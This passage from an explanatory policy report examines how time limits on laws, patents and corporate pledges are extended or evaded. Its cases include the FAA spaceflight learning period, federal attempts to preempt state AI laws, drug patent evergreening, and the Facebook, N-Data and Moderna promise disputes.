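Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act to govern space tourism in 2004, just after a private craft had reached space for the first time. Under the Act, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches to protect people on the ground, but for eight years it could not regulate a spacecraft's design to protect those on board. It could act only against a feature that had already killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly done so. Companies had to warn passengers in writing that the government had not certified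 the vehicle as safe.

Supporters argued that nobody yet knew what a safe passenger spacecraft looked like, and that early rules would lock the industry into unproven designs. They called the eight years a learning period. James Oberstar, a House Democrat, accused them of a "tombstone mentality", because regulators would have to wait for a death. The House passed the bill 269 to 120.

The period was to end in December 2012. An aviation law moved the date to October 2015, and a six-month extension followed. In November 2015 Congress settled on October 2023, a compromise between the House bill's 2025 and the Senate bill's 2020. After several stopgap extensions, the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 moved the end date to 1 January 2028, lengthening the period from eight years to 23.

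The reason given for each extension was that companies had flown too little, which was true for a long time. The industry developed much more slowly than Congress had expected. Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight in October 2014, killing a pilot, and paying passengers did not fly on American private craft until 2021. Setting the end date by a number of passenger flights would have fit this reasoning better than a calendar date, which kept passing before companies had flown enough.

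By 2023 that excuse was weaker. In a review required by the 2015 law, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended letting the learning period expire on schedule and giving the FAA the staff to develop rules gradually. The review was independent and timely, so it met the test that Molloy and colleagues proposed. Industry groups wanted more time to write voluntary standards first, and Congress extended the period despite RAND's advice.

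Letting the learning period expire would have had modest drawbacks. No safety rule would have taken effect that day. The FAA would only have gained the power to propose rules, and would then have had to consult on them, probably for years.

### Must-pass bills and grandfather clauses

Congress often attaches renewals to bills it cannot easily reject, such as the annual defence and spending bills. It extended the surveillance powers in a defence spending act in 2009, a stopgap budget in 2019 and a defence authorisation act in 2023. It renewed Price-Anderson in spending laws in 2003 and 2024, and has extended the spaceflight learning period mostly in aviation bills.

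As Gerry pointed out, an end date gives opponents an advantage because they need only withhold their votes. Bundling largely cancels it, since they must vote against soldiers' pay to stop a renewal inside a defence bill. The record also no longer shows how many members supported the renewal itself, so the votes for the 2023 bill in the table above are a very poor measure of support for Section 702. But bundling is not always a trick. Congress has limited time for separate votes, and some provisions are bundled because few people object to them.

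Grandfather clauses keep a benefit alive after its end date, but they also give Congress time to bargain over changes. If reactors had lost their insurance overnight in 1987, or if intelligence collection had stopped at midnight on 12 June 2026, Congress would probably have renewed both laws in a rush and without changes. The Brennan Center objected to warnings that surveillance would "go dark" because such warnings put pressure on members to accept a renewal without a warrant rule. Extra time helps whichever side expects to gain strength, which in late 2026 is the reformers.

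The effect of a transition clause depends on how long it lasts. Section 702's ends within a year of the last court approval, so it delays the decision. Price-Anderson's lasts for a reactor's whole life, so the end date hardly matters for existing plants. Officials can also extend a short clause by getting a new approval just before the deadline. The court approved the 2026 collection in March, about a month before the law was due to end.

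These three cases are not enough to establish a renewal rate, which requires counts of the kind described earlier, and in all three the provisions benefited well-organised agencies or companies. The cases also cannot show what would have happened without end dates. Congress might have reformed Section 215 after the Snowden leak even if the section had been permanent, although the Senate's resistance in 2015 makes that doubtful. A better test would compare how much Congress amended the 14 PATRIOT Act sections that became permanent in 2006 with how much it amended those that kept an end date. That comparison would also be flawed, because Congress left the end dates on the most controversial sections.

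### Proposals to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters made an argument similar to the one for spaceflight, saying that AI was a young industry and that fifty sets of rules would slow it down while China caught up. But the learning period had restrained a federal agency that still licensed every launch, whereas the AI proposal would have overridden state laws without replacing them with any federal safety rules.

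The budget bill containing the bar passed the House 215 to 214. In the Senate, supporters tied the bar to federal money for broadband, and Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Some of the 99, including Cruz, joined only when defeat was certain, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. Still, the bar had passed the House as part of a must-pass bill and lost badly when the Senate voted on it separately. Its opponents were also well organised. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it, and the states stood to lose powers.

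Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language in November, which they hoped to put in the defence bill. It did not make the final text. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Six months later, however, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

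Colorado is a possible exception. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's legislators had already been unhappy with the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

As of December 2026, no federal statute bars state AI laws. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

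The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have extended through fiscal year 2035 a temporary 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). An AI safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced systems.

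The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan published an explanation that calls instead for a federal "floor", under which stricter state laws would survive. A three-year bar on state laws would reopen the whole dispute in its third year, with the industry asking for an extension, as spaceflight companies did. Under a floor, stricter states would keep their powers throughout, so a lapse or an extension would matter much less to them.

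## Drug patents: market data on whether protection outlasts its term

Congress extended surveillance powers and liability caps by moving their end dates. A drug patent usually expires on schedule, and the dispute is over whether the manufacturer can still keep out generics, which are cheaper copies of the drug sold by other companies. If it does so through later patents, deals with rivals or a new version of the drug, it has evaded the patent's time limit. The most direct measure of its success is effective market life, the time between a drug's approval and the first sale of a generic.

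### The exchange of 1984

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 addressed two complaints. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, trace both to a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a new drug works. Manufacturers complained that clinical trials used up part of their patent terms, since they normally apply for a patent soon after discovering a drug. If a patent issued in 1970 and the trials lasted until 1975, only 12 of its 17 years remained. Generic companies complained that they had to run full trials to copy any drug approved after 1962. As a result, more than 100 such drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even after their patents had expired.

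Under the Act, a manufacturer can recover some of the lost time on one patent per drug. It gets back all the time that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent on its review and half the time it spent on testing. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the patent cannot run more than 14 years past approval. If testing took T years, review took R years and the patent had L years left at approval, the extension is the smallest of

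T/2 + R, 5, and 14 − L.

A US drug patent can be extended by half the time the drug spent in testing plus all the time it spent in review, but by no more than five years and to no more than 14 years from approval. Suppose a drug spends six years in testing and one in review, and has nine years of patent left at approval. The formula gives four years and both limits would allow five, so the company recovers four of the seven years it lost, and its patent lasts 13 years from approval. A new active ingredient also gets five years without generic competition, whether or not it has a patent.

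Generic companies gained a short approval route that lets them rely on the original trials and show only that their product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. Generics now fill 90% of American prescriptions, up from 13% in 1984, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO, 2026).

The Act also covers disputes over patents still in force. Manufacturers report their patents to the FDA, which lists them in the Orange Book. A generic company can apply early by asserting that a listed patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. If the manufacturer sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the generic company wins in court sooner. The first company to bring such a challenge can earn 180 days in which no other generic may compete with it. Without that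 reward, few companies would pay for a lawsuit that opened the market to all their rivals.

Extending the patent on an existing drug resembles the copyright extensions, but the public got the generic route in exchange. Congress also gave less to drugs already in development in 1984, which could recover at most two years. Any erosion would therefore have to come from what manufacturers did next, not from the restoration of patent time.

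### How manufacturers delay competition

Hemphill and Sampat illustrate the value of delaying generic entry with a drug that sells $1 billion a year. They assume that generics would take 80% of the market in their first year at a 40% discount, so a one-year delay transfers $1 billion × 0.8 × 0.4 = $320 million from buyers to the manufacturer.

One way to delay generics is to obtain more patents. A primary patent covers a drug's active ingredient. Secondary patents cover other features, such as a different salt or crystal form of the molecule, a slow-release tablet, or its use against a particular disease. Manufacturers apply for primary patents an average of 12 years before approval and for secondary patents an average of seven years before, so secondary patents tend to expire later. The median number of patents listed in the Orange Book per drug rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–1987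 to seven for those approved in 2012–2014.

Listing weak patents can also delay generic competition. The FDA does not check whether a listed patent covers the drug, and a lawsuit over an invalid or irrelevant patent blocks approval of the generic for up to 30 months, just as a lawsuit over a good one does. This tactic matters less than it once did. Since 2003, a patent listed after a generic company has applied no longer triggers another stay. Many challenges also now arrive four years after the drug's approval, the earliest date the law allows for a new active ingredient, so the stay ends by about the eighth year, when the primary patent often has several years left.

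Manufacturers have also paid challengers to delay entering the market. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer earns $900 million a year without competition. If a generic enters, the manufacturer will earn $300 million and the generic company $200 million. If the manufacturer instead pays the generic company $250 million to wait a year, it keeps $650 million, the generic company earns more than it would by competing, and buyers keep paying the full price. The 180-day reward makes such deals more effective, because other generic companies may be unable to enter until the first challenger has used or lost it.

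The Supreme Court ruled on these payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, had settled patent suits by paying generic companies to stay out of the market until 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. An appeals court had found the deals lawful because they kept nobody out for longer than the patent would have. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a large, unexplained payment may show that the manufacturer is buying more protection than its patent would have secured in court. It did not ban the payments outright, so judges must weigh each deal, and since then they have struggled to decide what counts as a payment. For example, a manufacturer can overpay a generic company for some service, or promise not to sell its own unbranded version during the 180 days.

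Some manufacturers file batches of petitions with the FDA shortly before it is due to approve a generic, because the agency has to answer them. Others move patients to a new version of the drug before the old one faces competition, a tactic critics call product hopping. A pharmacist can normally substitute a generic only for a product with the same dosage form and strength, so a generic copy of the old version is of little use to a patient whose prescription is for the new one.

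### Copaxone and Humira

Teva's Copaxone, an injection for multiple sclerosis, had both a late generic and a product hop. The FDA approved it on 20 December 1996, and its key patent expired on 24 May 2014. The first generic arrived in June 2015, more than 18 years after approval, according to *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (2025). Copaxone's sales in the year before that were $3.1 billion. Under Hemphill and Sampat's assumptions, the 13 months between patent expiry and the first generic cost buyers about $1.1 billion.

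In January 2014, four months before the patent expired, Teva introduced a stronger version of Copaxone that patients inject three times a week instead of daily. *The $5 Billion Hop* (Patel and Kesselheim, 2023) describes how Teva used a price increase to move patients to it, costing those who pay for medicines billions of dollars. The June 2015 generic copied the daily version. A generic of the newer version arrived in October 2017, after a federal court found four of that version's patents invalid. Patients who switched in 2014 therefore had no generic of the version they were taking until almost 21 years after Copaxone's approval.

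Humira, AbbVie's arthritis drug, is the best-known case. The FDA approved it in December 2002, its main patent expired in 2016, and the first competing version went on sale in the United States in January 2023. But Humira is a biologic, a drug grown in living cells. A separate law governs copies of biologics, so studies based on the Orange Book leave Humira out.

### How much time later patents add on paper

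Kapczynski, Park and Sampat (2012), in *Polymorphs and Prodrugs and Salts (Oh My!)*, read the claims of all 1,304 patents listed for a large set of new drugs approved up to 2005, of which 432 had at least one patent. They classified a patent as an independent secondary patent only if it did not claim the active molecule. For drugs that also had a patent on the molecule, they measured how much later the last secondary patent expired than the last molecule patent. Secondary patents on formulations added 4.7 years on average, as did those on salts and other variants, while those on uses added 4.9 years.

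About a third of the drugs had no patent on the molecule, usually because chemists already knew of it. For these, Kapczynski and colleagues measured how long secondary patents lasted beyond regulatory exclusivity, which generally ends five years after approval, and found gaps of about nine to ten years. Reviews such as *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* quote averages of 6.3 to 7.4 years for both groups combined. These averages overstate how long a typical secondary patent outlasts the original one, because they include drugs that had no original patent.

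Manufacturers also seem to favor their best-selling drugs when adding patents. Drugs in the top quarter by sales were 18 percentage points more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have an independent secondary patent that the company applied for after approval. Kapczynski and colleagues took this as a sign that companies were deliberately trying to extend their most lucrative monopolies. They did not account for litigation, and noted that courts might strike down many of these patents.

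A widely quoted figure from *May Your Drug Price Be Evergreen* (Feldman, 2018) is that 78% of new patent and exclusivity records in the Orange Book concerned existing drugs, so companies were largely "recycling and repurposing" old medicines. The percentage sounds worse than it is, because there are always far more old drugs than new ones. If 30 new drugs and one in ten of 1,000 existing drugs each add a record in a year, existing drugs account for 100 of the 130 records, or 77%, although nine out of ten of them added nothing. The 78% is also a share of entries, and an entry may protect a minor use that no generic company needs.

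### When generics actually arrive

Hemphill and Sampat (2012), in *Evergreening, patent challenges, and effective market life in pharmaceuticals*, studied drugs that first faced generic competition between 2001 and 2010. Generic companies mostly challenged weaker patents that expired late. In an earlier draft, 125 drugs had been challenged, but only 27 of the challenges were to a patent on the active ingredient, according to Written Description's *Hemphill & Sampat on Pharma Market Life* (2011). Effective market life hardly changed over the decade and was similar for drugs with high and low sales. Hemphill and Sampat concluded that challenges limited the effect of evergreening by keeping protection at its historical level.

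Their 2025 article extends the data to 826 drugs approved between 1985 and 2020. For those whose first generic won approval between 2000 and 2023, the last patent was due to expire an average of 17.5 years after the drug's approval, but the generic came after an average of 13.0 years. The average time to the first generic has stayed between about 12 and 14 years since 2000, although the number of patents per drug kept growing. The share of drugs whose patents were challenged by generic companies also grew, from 21% of those approved in 1985–1987 to nearly 80% of those approved between 2005 and 2010.

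Court results help explain why the later, secondary patents did so little on average. In cases that went to judgment, manufacturers won 92% of the time on primary patents and 32% of the time on secondary ones. Many cases settle, so these rates may not hold for all disputes. But the timing of generic entry also suggests that secondary patents are weaker. Among drugs that now have a generic, 65% of secondary patents were still in force when the FDA approved the generic, compared with 24% of primary patents.

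Hemphill and Sampat call the result "a rough stalemate". Unlike the scattered losers in Olson's theory, generic companies can afford to fight, and the 180-day reward gives them a financial reason to challenge doubtful patents. None of the sunset clauses discussed so far pays anyone to defend the end date. But the arrangement is expensive, because brand-name companies spend money obtaining and listing patents that generic companies then spend money defeating.

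Morris and Kresh (2024), in *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited*, reached a similar figure using a different method. They found an average effective patent life of 13.35 years across more than 100 of the top-selling drugs of 2012. The number of patents on a drug did not correlate significantly with how long it went without competition.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) produced its *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study Report* (2024) after Senator Thom Tillis asked it to check the data behind proposals for patent reform. The report covers 25 drug applications for 13 active ingredients or combinations, including best-sellers and some older drugs in new forms. Each had between one and 27 listed patents. Where a generic had arrived, it took about three to 16 years.

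That range is hard to interpret because the officials started a new count for every separately approved version of a drug. Their dates for Lyrica, a drug for nerve pain and seizures, and Ambien, a sleeping pill, show how much this choice affects the range.

| Product | FDA approval | First generic | Years for this version | Years since the drug's first approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrica capsule | Dec 2004 | July 2019 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
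| Lyrica solution | Jan 2010 | July 2019 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| Lyrica CR (slow release) | Oct 2017 | April 2021 | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Ambien tablet | Dec 1992 | April 2007 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Ambien CR (slow release) | Sept 2005 | Oct 2010 | 5.1 | 17.8 |

The shortest figure in the study, three and a half years, is for Lyrica CR, whose active ingredient had already been on sale for nearly 13 years. Ambien CR came out 19 months before generic tablets of the original, so patients who switched to it had to wait until late 2010 for a generic of the new version. The table also includes patent challenges. Lyrica CR's formulation patents run until May 2027, but a generic company won a ruling that its product did not infringe them.

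### Why the studies disagree

Kapczynski and colleagues measured the time that patents would add if everyone obeyed them, while Hemphill and Sampat measured when competitors arrived, so both findings can be right. Secondary patents nominally added nearly five years for drugs with a patent on the molecule, and generics arrived four and a half years before the last patent expired. The samples and starting points differ, so the similarity of the two figures is partly luck, but it suggests that challenges, settlements and products designed around the patents remove much of the extra time.

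Forecasts based on lists of patents can be wrong for the same reason. In 2012 Amin and Kesselheim identified 108 patents on two HIV drugs, ritonavir and Kaletra, and warned that together they could delay generics until at least 2028. The USPTO records that a generic of Kaletra had launched by September 2023, before the drug's listed patents had expired, after the owner formally disclaimed patent rights. The patents could have delayed generics for longer if the owner had kept those rights.

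The lack of correlation between patent numbers and market life is weaker evidence than Morris and Kresh suggest. A manufacturer has most reason to add patents when its original protection is short or missing, as it was for a third of the drugs in Kapczynski and colleagues' sample. If those extra patents brought such drugs up to the usual 13 years, every drug would end up with about the same protection, and the number of patents would appear to make no difference. A stable average likewise shows that protection has not grown, but not how long it would have lasted without the secondary patents.

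Effective market life also leaves out drugs that have no generic yet, such as the cancer drug Imbruvica, which the FDA approved in 2013 and which still had none when the USPTO reported. Hemphill and Sampat add that they used the date the FDA approved a generic, and that a settlement can delay the launch past that date. The measure misses product hopping almost completely. Copaxone's effective market life ends in June 2015, although many patients were by then taking a version with no competitor.

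Spending data can show effects that expiry dates do not. In *Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending*, Vernaz and colleagues analysed pharmacy invoices from one Swiss canton and found that follow-on versions of drugs had kept their market share and raised overall health costs. The effect may differ in size in the United States, where prices and substitution rules are different, but the result supports the concern about patients switching before generics arrive.

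The USPTO wrote that the 25 applications in its study were too few for general findings, and it recommended larger studies. IPO nevertheless cites the study as finding that follow-on patents do not systematically delay generics. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that the number of patents on a drug is a poor predictor of when a generic will arrive. This weakens the arguments of campaign groups that rely on patent counts. Mossoff, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this criticism of I-MAK, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines.

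### Do later patents reward real improvements?

Manufacturers say their later patents protect new and useful inventions, and that terms such as "evergreening" are unfair or describe a few outliers, according to Hickey and Ward (2024) in *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing*, a Congressional Research Service report. The Cato Institute's *Evergreening Myth* objects that critics do not agree on whether a company is supposed to have prolonged its patent, its exclusivity, its price or its profits. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to look at the date competition begins.

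The legal argument is that a later patent covers only the improvement. Examiners grant one only if the invention is new and not obvious, and once the original patent expires, anyone may copy the original drug. Generic companies can also leave a patented use off their labels. A generic of Mirapex, for example, came out while patents on using the drug for restless legs were still in force. Improvements can matter to patients too, since someone who injects a drug three times a week instead of every day may be less likely to miss doses.

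The usual answer is that many of these patents fail when challenged, as the 32% win rate shows. The right to copy the old version is also worth less if doctors have stopped prescribing it, and a real improvement does not justify whatever price the manufacturer sets. The three-times-weekly version of Copaxone was more convenient, but the manufacturer earned the full monopoly price on the whole drug, most of which was two decades old. Nobody has weighed these benefits and costs across the industry. *Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs*, for example, covers 206 drugs but does not assess whether the new formulations were better.

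Manufacturers have a stronger argument about drugs that take a long time to test. Patent restoration returns only half of the testing time, and caps limited more than half of the extensions companies received. Drugs with longer trials therefore spend less time on the market without competitors. Hemphill and Sampat cite evidence that, as a result, companies invest too little in cancer drugs that need long trials. Secondary patents nominally make up for the lost time, but generic companies often defeat them. If Congress wants to reward long trials, returning more of the lost time on the primary patent would do so more reliably than leaving companies to fight over secondary ones.

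### India's rule and American enforcement

India tries to prevent the problem when a company applies for the patent. Section 3(d) of its Patents Act, in force since 2005, excludes new uses of known substances, and new forms of them unless they increase efficacy. In 2013 India's Supreme Court applied this rule to refuse Novartis a patent on a crystal form of the active ingredient in its leukaemia drug Gleevec, because Novartis had not shown that the form treated patients better. In the United States, where Novartis had a patent on the crystal form, the first generic arrived in February 2016, seven months after the key patent and its paediatric extension expired.

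Kapczynski and colleagues estimated that, in a country whose patents otherwise resembled those in the United States, a ban on secondary patents would free 36% of new medicines for generic production and shorten protection by four to five years on the rest. These figures are upper limits, since the estimate doesn't account for patents that courts would have struck down anyway. But they may be closer to the truth in poorer countries, where generic companies have no 180-day reward for challenging patents and less money for lawsuits. Kapczynski and colleagues also note that Indian examiners have not applied India's restriction on such patents consistently. A drawback of the restriction is that a change that makes a medicine easier to take but no more effective may not get a patent.

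American enforcement has concentrated on the Orange Book. The Federal Trade Commission challenged a large set of listings as improper in 2023 and 2024, and challenged more than 200 of them again in May 2025. Many covered devices such as inhalers and injector pens. *Is Patent "Evergreening" Restricting Access to Medicine/Device Combination Products?* (Beall, Nickerson et al., 2016) had examined the concern that device patents could keep generics off the market after the patents on the medicine expired. In December 2024 a federal appeals court ordered Teva to remove several inhaler patents because they did not claim the active ingredient. Removing a patent from the list prevents an automatic stay, but the owner can still sue over it.

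The Supreme Court gave generic companies another win in June 2026 when it ended a patent case against Hikma, which sells a generic heart drug with a patented use left off its label. Lawyers told Law360 in *Generics Cos. Get More Freedom In High Court Patent Ruling* that the decision would show other generic companies how to avoid such suits. The industry claims that a use patent protects only that use, and the ruling makes this claim more accurate. Brachmann (2026) reported in *Hikma Ruling Looms Large in House IP Subcommittee Hearing* that a House subcommittee was holding a hearing on generic drugs at about the time of the ruling.

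Defeating one patent may not be enough to get a generic drug approved. Norwich Pharmaceuticals persuaded a court that patent claims to a crystal form of rifaximin, an antibiotic for irritable bowel syndrome, were obvious, according to the law firm Finnegan. But the FDA refuses to approve Norwich's generic until 2029, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in June 2026 (Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms FDA Can Block Norwich's IBS Generic*).

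Courts were also considering new limits on patent challenges before the Patent Office's appeal board in the second half of 2026, according to Law360's *4 Patent Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026). The limits depend on when a patent was issued. Their effect on medicines may be small, because a generic company that wins before the board does not earn the 180-day reward, so most of the important drug cases go to court. Similar limits on court challenges would be more serious, because those challenges are the main reason effective market life has stayed near 13 years.

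## Company promises outside AI: enforcement records and comparison studies

Generic drug companies challenge weak patents because they profit when a patent is struck down. Few challengers stand to profit as much from holding a company to its public promises, so enforcement depends more on regulators and courts. Their records give the wording of a promise and the date a company departed from it, but they cover only breaches that somebody noticed and pursued. Studies comparing companies that did and did not make a promise can measure average behaviour, including promises kept. These studies are prone to self-selection bias, because companies that choose to make a promise may already differ from those that do not.

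### Facebook's answer to the European Commission

In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. Facebook told officials on the notification form, and again in reply to a written question, that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp users' accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal on 3 October. In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms of service to allow it to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

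Investigators then found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The largest previous fine for misleading the Commission in a merger review was €50,000 (Cleary Gottlieb, *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information*, 2017). Facebook's €110 million fine was about half the legal maximum of 1% of annual turnover, and the Commission gave credit for cooperation. The fine was less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

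It is hard to say what Facebook gained from its incorrect answer about matching user accounts. In 2014 officials had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible, and had concluded that it would still not harm competition. EU law allows the Commission to revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information, but the Commission said this one did not. It therefore left the approval in place, which the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*.

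Facebook had also never promised to keep the accounts separate. The Commission fined it for wrongly describing what it could do. If matching the accounts really had been impossible in 2014 and Facebook's engineers had found a way two years later, the Commission could not have fined the company under this rule. Officials who want a promise can make approval conditional on one, and a company that breaks such a condition risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover.

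### A thousand-dollar licence

In 1994 the chip maker National Semiconductor promised that if a standards group chose its NWay technology, it would license the technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. It confirmed this in a letter of 7 June 1994. The group, part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), was designing Fast Ethernet, a way of connecting computers ten times faster than the existing Ethernet. Its members wanted new equipment to work with old, so two connected devices had to agree automatically on a speed. National offered NWay, on which it had applied for a patent, for this purpose. Other companies had alternatives, and the group also considered leaving the feature out.

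According to the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *In the Matter of Negotiated Data Solutions LLC* (2008), members of the group relied on National's offer when they voted for NWay. The FTC said the promise also helped National sell more of its own products, because it removed worries about future costs and so sped up completion of the standard. Manufacturers went on to build NWay into hundreds of millions of devices, and by 2001 they had no commercially workable alternative.

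National had sold the patents in 1998 to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by its former employees, and had given Vertical a copy of the letter. By late 2001 Vertical was short of money. In March 2002 it wrote to the IEEE offering licences on "reasonable terms and conditions", and claimed that this offer replaced National's. It did not mention the $1,000. It then drew up a list of about 64 target companies and demanded a fee for each device they sold.

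If all 64 had accepted the original offer, Vertical would have received $64,000. It expected more than $20 million a year from the new terms, and the patents ran until 2014. Several companies sent the $1,000, but Vertical refused it. In late 2003 Vertical transferred the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), whose owner had been Vertical's patent lawyer and had known about the letter since 1998.

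The FTC brought its case in January 2008, almost six years after Vertical's letter, and N-Data settled without admitting a violation. The settlement bars N-Data from enforcing the patents against anyone it has not first offered the $1,000 licence. A company that lets the offer lapse faces a fee of at most $35,000. The FTC (2008) told the IEEE that it had chosen this figure for this case alone.

The commissioners split three to two. In the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008), the majority explained why it had not left the matter to private lawsuits. Most of the manufacturers had no contract with National, and those that could pass a higher fee on to customers had little reason to fight it. The majority relied on an earlier case against Orkin, a pest-control company that had sold lifetime treatment for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee. But it limited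 its reasoning to the setting of industry standards, and wrote that "a mere departure from a previous licensing commitment" would probably not break the law.

Majoras (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, doubted that anyone had suffered. Nobody had accepted National's offer before 2002. Only three companies had signed licences with Vertical, and only one had paid materially more than $1,000. The IEEE had posted Vertical's letter on its website without objecting to the new terms, and other patent holders had changed their letters too. Orkin's customers were more than 200,000 individuals with signed contracts, whereas N-Data's supposed victims were large computer makers that could have signed a licence years earlier.

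These facts reduce the damage, but they matter less to whether N-Data had a right to raise the price. The patent office did not issue the patents until 1997, so a manufacturer in 1995 had little reason to hurry, and nothing in an offer open to "any requesting party" suggested that it should. The narrower, practical lesson is that paying the thousand dollars while the offer stood would have turned National's promise into a contract, and Vertical had bought the patents subject to existing licences.

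### Moderna's pledge and its last paragraph

On 8 October 2020 the American company Moderna, which was developing a COVID-19 vaccine, announced that it would not enforce its related patents against other makers of COVID-19 vaccines "while the pandemic continues". It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic. Nobody paid Moderna for this, so any benefit it received was goodwill. Pfizer and BioNTech were already testing a rival vaccine based on the same mRNA technology.

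Moderna narrowed the pledge on 7 March 2022. It promised never to enforce the patents against companies supplying vaccines solely to 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said vaccine supply no longer limited access elsewhere, and that it expected other companies there to respect its patents. In August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, starting in the United States and Germany. It sought damages for sales after 8 March 2022 and did not try to take their vaccine off the market, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*.

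When the dispute reached England, Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization ended the global emergency. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice accepted much of their reading. He held that the pledge covered companies already making vaccines, even those that believed they were using only their own technology. Moderna had argued that the pandemic period ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more doses than it could use. The judge disagreed because a pandemic affects the whole world and cannot end one country at a time. He also held that a patent owner who says it will not enforce a patent consents to its use. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had Moderna's permission for the 17 months between the pledge and the narrower statement.

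They lost on the 14 months that followed, because the judge found that Moderna could withdraw its permission at any time without notice. A contract would have prevented that. Under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters, a public offer can become a contract when somebody does what it asks, as when a person returns a lost watch to claim a reward. But the pledge ended with the standard caution that American companies use to protect themselves against investor lawsuits. Moderna described its forward-looking statements, including the one about patents, as "neither promises nor guarantees", and told readers not to rely on them unduly. The judge concluded that Moderna had made no offer that anyone could accept.

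Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, blames that standard wording, but it was not the only obstacle. Pfizer and BioNTech conceded that the pledge had played no part in their decision to make a vaccine, and they had agreed to supply the British government with 30 million doses three months before Moderna published it. The judge held that they had neither accepted an offer nor given anything in return for one. A manufacturer that had built a factory because of the pledge would have had a better case on both points, though the caution would still have been an obstacle. The judge thought such a company should have asked Moderna for a written agreement and would probably have got one.

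The change clearly weakened Moderna's pledge for manufacturers selling in richer countries, who received nothing in return. It strengthened the promise to the 92 poorer countries, which no longer ended with the pandemic. Moderna announced the change openly, and the reason it gave was true of Britain, where 91% of people had received at least one dose by February 2022. But Moderna had tied the original pledge to the pandemic, not to vaccine supply, and on the judge's reading the pandemic was not over.

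In *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025), the English Court of Appeal upheld Moderna's main patent. A court in Düsseldorf ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to disclose their profits and pay compensation, and they appealed. In the United States, the patent office's appeal board struck down two of Moderna's patents, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025).

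### Breaches that nobody hears about

No regulator or judge in these disputes held a company to a promise simply because the company had made it. The European Commission applied a rule against misleading officials. The FTC used a general power over unfair conduct, and the case settled, so no court tested its theory. The English court treated the pledge as permission that the company could withdraw. None of the companies had put up a hostage of the kind Williamson described.

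All of the changes also came to light because the companies had to reveal them. WhatsApp could not link accounts without publishing new terms, Vertical could not collect fees without writing to the people who owed them, and Moderna had to tell its rivals that its permission had ended. Many other promises are easier to break in private. For example, a company that has promised to test a product thoroughly, as some AI developers have, can shorten the tests without telling anyone.

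Like the famous sunset clauses, case files therefore cannot show how often companies break their promises. Suppose companies make 100 promises and break 30, and regulators pursue five of the breaches. The files would contain five broken promises and no kept ones. They would look the same if companies had broken only five promises and regulators had pursued every breach.

### Responsible Care and the companies that stayed out

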